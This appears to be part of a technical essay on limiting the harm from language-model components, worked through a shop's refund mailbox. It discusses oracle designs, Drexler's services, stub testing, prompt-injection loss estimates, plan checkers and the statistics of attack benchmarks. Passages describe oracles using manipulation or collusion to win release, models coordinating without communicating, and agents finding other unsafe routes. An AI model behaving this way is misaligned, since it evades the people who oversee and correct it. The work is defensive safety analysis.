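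An oracle much more capable than the people who question it might use manipulation, blackmail or bribery to get more control, or give answers that eventually led to its release. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which at least one possible answer leads to the oracle's release, the oracle can find that answer, and release brings it the highest possible reward. The paper proposes two designs meant to be safe even under these conditions.

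The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list *L* of answers that people believe to be safe. The list might contain just "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one that could do harm. The mailbox's reduced format similarly allows 32 possible records, or 5 bits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same number to show how the protection can fail. A user who needs one of 1,024 answers asks two oracles for 5 bits each. Each half may be safe alone, but nobody has checked the 1,024 ways the halves can combine. If both oracles gain from being released, each can supply half of a dangerous message. The remedy is to verify and reward the first answer before asking for the second. A single oracle that answers several questions should likewise have an objective that counts only the reward for its next answer, so that it gains nothing from planning a series of answers.

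The shop can't fully follow this advice. It may take weeks to learn that a category was wrong, and by then the model will have sorted thousands more emails. Trying each of the 32 records once shows the effect of a single record, but not of a day's sequence, which could fill the staff's queue.

The second design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with answers that change the outcome they describe. If an oracle predicts that a company will do well and investors believe it, the prediction may come true for that reason alone. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future dangers wants the opposite, a warning that prevents what it predicts. The design works as follows:

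1. The oracle gives an answer *o* about some measurable quantity *F*, such as next year's profit.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for being close to it.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterwards.

The reward is

R = I<sub>E</sub> · S(F, o)

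where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The expected reward is highest when *o* is the value of *F* to expect if nobody reads the answer. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because every answer that people read has a reward of zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 60% of the prediction plus 70% of what the profit would otherwise have been. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and the actual profit is 7.8 if people see the prediction. An oracle rewarded for matching the actual profit would do best to predict 10.5, because the profit would then also be 10.5. As expected, the network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the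 others.

The design suits only questions whose answers an automatic system can check. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even after an erasure. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might take the second's influence into account. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

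The shop could use the same idea when it scores its model. On a random 2% of emails, or 20 a day, the controller could hide the model's record and let the staff decide from the email alone. Only those emails would count towards the score, because otherwise a persuasive summary could score as well as a correct one.

All this assumes that the system tries to maximise the reward its designers chose. If training has given it some other aim, a reward of zero won't deter it from giving a harmful answer. A fixed list of safe answers still restricts what any single call can do, whatever the system's aim, so it is the more reliable of the two ideas for a language model whose tendencies nobody fully knows.

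### Drexler's services and roles

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that a highly capable system has to be one agent with one goal. He describes general intelligence as a collection of services that perform particular tasks. A translator, for example, is a fixed function that takes text and returns text. Fixed functions can't negotiate or adapt to another system's purpose, so Drexler argues that designers can cleanly avoid collusion that depends on negotiating or adapting in this way.

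He also expects optimisation to make services safer if developers count unneeded abilities as a drawback. Just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system won't plan a vehicle's route.

Current language models fit this description only partly. The mailbox's model can probably write computer programs as well as sort emails, an ability the shop doesn't need and the developer hasn't removed. A small classifier trained only on the shop's mail would be closer to what Drexler describes. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed between calls, but its output depends on its context, so two models that read each other's text can adapt to each other. Copies with the same bias can make the same choice without communicating.

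In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler relies more on separating roles. People supply goals as prompts, and generative models propose a range of plans. Independent critics help select a plan, and other agents carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. He stresses that very capable models could fill any of these roles. The structure is meant to make failures less catastrophic even if the models' aims are imperfect.

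How much the critics help depends largely on how independent they are. If one model proposes a plan and a copy of it judges the plan, the measurements of shared errors suggest that the copy will often miss the same flaws. Drexler asks for diverse systems, but two models from different companies may be less diverse than they look. Budgets and schedules enforced by ordinary code don't have this weakness.

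### Whether bounded calls add up to an agent

Drexler concedes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could combine services to behave like a complex agent, including a single general one, and he takes seriously the risk that troublesome behaviour could emerge unintentionally. The ordinary agent loop is one such combination of services. The model retains nothing between calls, but the growing context lets a sequence of calls pursue a task for hours. Keeping every call short and simple therefore doesn't prevent the whole system from pursuing a goal.

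Defenders of code-controlled designs can reply that the controller fixes the goal and the memory. Drexler's essay supports much of this reply, since it describes systems in which people set the goal and each task has limits on time and money. In the mailbox example, every call starts with the same instructions and one new email. The model can't give itself another task, and the controller doesn't show it its earlier outputs.

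The reply is convincing for the mailbox, although some memory exists outside the program even there. A customer may quote one of the eight reply templates in a later email, which gives the model a little information about an earlier choice. The reply is much weaker if the shop lets the model write notes about customers for use in later calls. It fails if the model can write its own next instruction or add to a list of remaining tasks, because its output then sets part of the goal.

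A model can also have a harmful tendency without having memory. The model that missed 20 valid claims a day had the same bias in every call, and the losses accumulated in the shop's accounts. The controller can set what the shop asks the model to do, but not the tendencies the model acquired in training. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives include prolonging conversations. Each of its replies is only text, but the people who receive them carry their effects from one reply to the next.

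The question of whether such a system "has goals" may be partly a dispute about words. A reviewer can avoid it by listing every value that remains stored after a model call ends, who or what writes it, and which later calls read it. If a model can change a value that determines its later instructions, the shop should have code or a person approve the change. The list won't reveal a bias that every call repeats, so the shop also has to compare the accumulated results with records the model can't influence.

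## Testing the system and stating the remaining risk

The builder can remove the model and give the mailbox's controller every answer the format allows. This shows what the controller would do if the model made a rare mistake, obeyed an attacker or pursued an aim of its own, which a trial on last month's emails can't show.

### The stub test

A stub is a small piece of code that takes the place of a real component during a test. Here it replaces the model and returns whatever the tester chooses:

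1. List every outcome of a model call that the controller can distinguish. Include failures, timeouts and cut-off answers as well as valid records.
2. Replace the payment and mail functions with versions that only record each request.
3. Prepare an email and a database for each situation the controller treats differently, such as a customer with one returned order or with none.
4. Run the controller with every outcome in every situation, and list the actions it requests.
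5. Decide whether each result would be acceptable even if an attacker had chosen it.

Let *O* be the set of outcomes from step 1, and let c(s, x, o) be the list of consequential actions that the controller carries out in state *s* after reading input *x* and receiving outcome *o*. The reachable set is

R(s, x) = { c(s, x, o) : o ∈ O }

If A(s, x) contains the results the shop can accept, the test passes when

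R(s, x) ⊆ A(s, x) for every s and x

Safety then doesn't depend on the model's conduct. If a result lies outside A(s, x), safety depends on the model never returning an outcome that leads to it, and the tester should write that assumption down. An empty list of actions also counts as a result, because doing nothing sometimes causes harm.

The first version of the mailbox fails. When a customer is owed $12 and the stub returns 50, the controller pays $50. To use this version safely, the shop would have to assume that no email can make the model return more than the sender is owed, which is implausible because a false claim may be enough.

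The revised mailbox pays only for orders that the warehouse has recorded as returned. Its format allows 32 records, and a failed call makes 33 outcomes. For a customer who has returned one $12 order, they lead to these results:

| Stub's answer | Outcomes | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request | 8 | Pays $12 and confirms it |
| Delivery question or product question | 16 | Pays nothing, and sends one of eight templates with a notice that it hasn't treated the email as a refund request |
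| Other | 8 | Passes the email to a person |
| Failed call | 1 | Passes the email to a person |

The shop can accept all of these if staff also check the list of returned orders still not refunded after two weeks. Safety now depends on the warehouse, the code and the staff instead of the model.

A day's 1,000 emails can produce 33<sup>1000</sup> sequences of outcomes, too many to run. For some harms, the tester can instead check a rule that must hold after every email, such as "the shop has never refunded more than an order's price". If the rule holds at the start and no single email can break it, no sequence of emails can break it either.

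The first version's format allows 800 million records even without the reply, so the tester can pick values on both sides of each condition: an amount of $50 or $51, a refund request or another category, and an order number that belongs to the sender, to someone else or to nobody. These values make 12 combinations, but they don't test any condition the tester has overlooked. The tester is less likely to overlook one after tracing the seven routes from output to action. If a second model checks the first, the tester should replace both with stubs and include cases where both make the same error, since models often share errors.

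Agents that choose their own steps are much harder to test this way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) puts the number of possible states at up to (K<sup>M</sup>)<sup>N</sup> · R<sup>N</sup>, for *N* agents that each take *M* steps, choose among *K* tools and may reconsider *R* times. A single agent with five tools and ten steps has nearly 10 million possible tool sequences, not counting variations in the arguments passed to each tool.

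The stub test, which may look too pessimistic, follows the same reasoning as advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In a 2025 post for the centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C equates the impact of a prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In the mailbox, an attacker who controls the model can only submit records, and the stub test measures how much harm those records can do.

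### What a compromised model could cost the shop

If an attacker chose every record the model returns, the controller in the first version could pay $50 for each of the day's 1,000 emails, a total of $50,000. The attacker could instead return $200 every time, which would send staff 1,000 doubtful claims totaling $200,000.

If 40 of the day's senders have a recorded return, the revised controller can automatically pay at most 40 × $50 = $2,000. With the 400 returns assumed in the biased-model example, the limit would be $20,000, so the shop should recalculate the limit when the number of returns changes.

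The shop owes that $2,000 anyway, so paying it isn't a loss. A compromised model does more harm by withholding the refunds until the two-week check finds them. It could also answer "other" every time, which would send all 1,000 emails to staff and, at three minutes each, create 50 hours of work in a day.

A full compromise is an extreme case, so the shop should also estimate the cost of ordinary errors and of a small attack. Suppose the model misclassifies 1% of emails, or ten a day, and that an attacker separately sends ten emails. If the average claim is $20, the comparison looks like this:

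| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% classification error | About $200 a day at most in wrong payments or missed refunds | One missed refund every two and a half days, and up to ten extra cases for staff each day |
| Ten emails from an attacker | $500 if all ten work | No more than the shop already owes the attacker, and up to ten extra cases for staff |

Both cases involve ten emails. Accidental errors occur on whichever emails confuse the model, but the attacker aims for the largest automatic payment each time. In the first version, a customer with a single $12 order could collect the whole $500.

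The 1% is also a poor measure of the attacker's chances. Even if each hostile email independently had only a 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one worked would be about 10% for ten emails (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>) and 63% for a hundred. The attacker could then send the successful email again. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues similarly for guardrails that rule out an unsafe flow of data instead of making it less likely, since a persistent attacker may need only one success.

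The harm from replies must be estimated separately, because no line of code limits it in dollars. In the first version, a compromised model could send 1,000 messages a day from the shop's real address, with any text that fits in 200 tokens. If each message linked to a fraudulent site, and one recipient in a hundred lost $300 there, customers would lose $3,000 a day, which is more than the revised version's entire limit on refunds. Other replies might promise money or insult the recipient. The eight templates prevent all such replies, though a customer may still get an irrelevant answer.

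### Checking each plan before it runs

The shop can test its controller once and use it for months. If a planner writes a new program for every request, each program needs its own test, and people can't do that by hand. CaMeLoT, the plan checker by Nikolaou and colleagues, automates part of this testing.

CaMeLoT turns a plan into a state machine in which every condition can freely take any of its branches and every loop can freely continue or stop. This resembles a stub test of the control flow, since the checker considers every branch regardless of which one a model would pick. CaMeLoT also labels each value with one of four sources, from most to least trusted: the program itself, the user, an outside tool or a quarantined model.

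The rules can cover whole sequences of actions. Two useful ones for a refund program would be:

**AG**(call_pay ⇒ return_confirmed)

**AG**(refund_request ⇒ **AF**(call_pay ∨ pass_to_person))

The first rule forbids payment before a confirmed return. **AF** means "eventually, on every path", so the second rule requires every refund request to lead to a payment or reach a person. A check of individual calls alone could not enforce the second rule, because there is no call to inspect when the program does nothing.

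Nikolaou and colleagues first tried to reproduce the policies that CaMeL checks at run time. They could fully express 22 of 28, and the others depend on facts known only once the program runs. They then compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks and without letting the planner repair rejected plans, as it usually can. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. Of the remaining 75 plans, both systems accepted 42, both blocked 17, CaMeLoT alone accepted nine, and CaMeL alone accepted seven. An agent that had to satisfy both systems would therefore have completed 42 of the 97 tasks.

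Another experiment used a simulated security team that investigates alerts and may disconnect a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer, and one unsafe plan to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that a model wrote, some of them after the user had asked the model to skip steps. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows what the new rules add but not how often real plans break them.

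Someone still has to write correct rules. In a third experiment, a model derived rules from the user's request by choosing among ten fixed forms, which code then turned into formulas. It identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. But a rule derived by a model is also model output, so it can't guarantee anything when the model errs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

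Because CaMeLoT can't test amounts, it can't confirm that a program refers refunds above $50 to a person. It also doesn't check what happens inside each tool, and it marks a value as untrusted whenever the source is uncertain, which blocks some safe plans. For the mailbox, whose code rarely changes, the stub test is more complete because it runs the actual conditions with actual amounts.

### How to read a test with no successful attacks

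Testing with real attacks remains useful because a stub test doesn't show how often a model fails. But a result of zero successful attacks is easy to misread. COBRA, for example, stopped all 199 attacks in STEER-Bench.

If attacks succeed with probability *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on medical trials, gives the general formula:

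p<sub>max</sub> = 1 − α<sup>1/n</sup>

With α = 0.05 and *n* = 199, the bound is about 1.5%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, which doctors call the rule of three.

The 1.5% bound would be correct only if the cases were independent and came from the same mix of attacks the system will face in use. STEER-Bench meets neither condition. Its 199 cases come from 101 tasks, because Zingrillo and colleagues tested some tasks under several attack configurations. If the attacks on each task all succeeded or all failed together, there would be only 101 independent cases and the bound would be 2.9%. If the same were true of all the attacks in each of the benchmark's nine domains, there would be only nine independent cases and the bound would be 28%. The correct bound is probably between these two. In its own tests of a defence, *PACE* (2026) accounts for shared tasks by resampling each task's attacks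 together when it calculates the uncertainty.

The second condition matters more. Suppose 1% of possible attacks get past a defence every time and the rest never do. A random sample of 199 would contain none of the successful attacks about 14% of the time. An attacker who found one could use it repeatedly and succeed every time, so a bound of 1.5% on the average attack's success rate would greatly understate the risk from that attacker. COBRA's proxies follow fixed rules, which makes all-or-nothing results likely. Asking which attacks the rules don't cover is therefore more useful than running more of the same ones.

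Smaller tests support even weaker conclusions. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had language models attack other models over several turns, mostly with five attempts for each combination. It warns against treating zero successes in so few attempts as a guarantee. With zero successes in five attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 45%. The attacking models also sometimes refused to write an attack, which a human attacker wouldn't do.

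When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The first question applies directly to tests of agents, because testers may leave some kinds of harm out of their count of successful attacks. They may also count a crashed run as a blocked attack. *PACE* reports such technical failures separately, and drops a result from its main table if they exceed 5%.

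A system can also have a low attack success rate and still be useless. Passing every email to a person would prevent all wrong automatic payments, but it would automate none of the work. Dantas and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left this share below 5% in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. A bounded component can't look for another route, so the figure may not apply to it. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, because each of the seven rests on one or two narrow studies.

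For honest errors, the shop can meet both conditions by checking a random sample of its own emails. If it finds five wrong categories in 500 emails, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%, or between four and 23 wrong categories a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need to check about 3,000 emails and find no errors.

### A published risk table

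Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, gives a rare example of a system whose developer rates the remaining risk openly. The system, from the IT company Happiest Minds, surrounds agents that write software with controls in ordinary code. The agents still choose their own steps, so they have much more freedom than a bounded component. These are the threats, the main controls and the risk that remains after them:

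| Threat | Main controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Human review, and a warning when an agent changes files outside the approved requirements | Medium |
| An agent gains extra permissions | A fixed list of permitted tools for each role | Low |
| Someone tampers with an agent's instructions | File fingerprints and an audit log | Low to medium |
| Passwords or keys leak | A scanner that looks for typical patterns | Low |
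| An agent keeps correcting itself without end | A limit of three attempts | Low |
| An agent misuses its access on an outsider's behalf | A list of blocked commands and file locations | Low to medium |
| A downloaded project contains hostile instructions | Blocked commands, a scan of changes and human confirmation | Low to medium |

The risk of prompt injection stays at medium because a hostile instruction can imitate a legitimate requirement. It might pass every automatic check, leaving only a human reviewer to notice it. The warning about unexpected files gives limited protection because it relies on the agent to report which requirement each change belongs to, and it comes after the change.

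The controls caught all 45 violations that Madatha deliberately introduced to test them, including altered files, forbidden tools and blocked commands. The formula for zero events would put the rate of missed violations below 6.4%, but this bound would be meaningless because Madatha constructed the violations to match the rules. Madatha writes that the results show nothing about how well the controls work in the field.

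The ratings are candid, but "medium" isn't tied to any likelihood or amount of loss. A manager couldn't tell from the table whether to accept the risk, pay for another control or cancel the project. David C recommends cancelling when a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, because he expects prompt injection to stay a risk that no product can fully remove.

### A statement the shop can use

A usable risk statement gives amounts and conditions that someone can check later. For the revised mailbox, it might contain:

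| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | The exact versions of the model, prompt, format and controller, and the permissions of the payment and mail accounts |
| Worst case if the model returns anything the format allows | With 40 recorded returns a day, up to $2,000 a day in refunds paid or withheld, all of it owed to customers. Up to 1,000 emails a day sent to staff. |
| Assumptions | The warehouse records returns correctly, the mail server detects forged senders, and the code records each refund before reading the next email |
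| Measured errors | Five wrong categories in 500 randomly chosen emails, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 2.3%. This doesn't cover deliberate attacks. |
| Harm the tests don't cover | Empty parcels, and wrong decisions by staff |
| Detection | A weekly list of returned orders without a refund after two weeks, and an alarm if staff receive more than 200 emails in a day |
| Decision | The name of the person who accepted the risk, and the date |

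The alarm can reveal an attack early. David C points out that attackers probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a rise in failed calls may be the first sign.

The statement applies only to the system the shop tested. Mandl and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, model version, inference parameters (such as temperature), tool configuration and permissions for each run. COBRA stores a fingerprint of each website and tool description that a user has approved, and blocks a changed description until the user approves it again. In STEER-Bench, four of five attacks that changed a description succeeded with this protection turned off. The shop could similarly program its controller not to start if the prompt, format or code no longer matched the tested version.

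Not every change requires every test:

| Change | Repeat the stub test? | Repeat the tests with a model? |
|---|---|---|
| New model or temperature | No, if the controller still enforces the format and handles failures the same way | Yes |
| New prompt | No | Yes |
| New field or wider range in the format | Yes | Yes |
| New tool, permission or controller code | Yes | Yes, if it changes what the model reads or what an attacker could gain |
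| Refund limit raised from $50 to $5,000 | Yes, and recalculate the losses | Yes, for attacks, because a success is worth more |
| New kind of mail, such as another language | Only if the controller treats it differently | Yes |

The stub test's result still holds when the model changes, because the stub stood in for every possible model. This helps when a supplier replaces models every few months. A supplier may also alter a model without changing its name, so the shop should regularly run a fixed set of emails through the model and look for differences in the output.

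Changes outside the shop's own program are easier to miss. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* lists among the risks outside services that change the format of their answers without notice. Suppose the warehouse's software starts marking an order as returned when the customer prints a postage label, instead of when the parcel arrives. The model, prompt, format and controller haven't changed, but the shop now pays for goods it may never receive.
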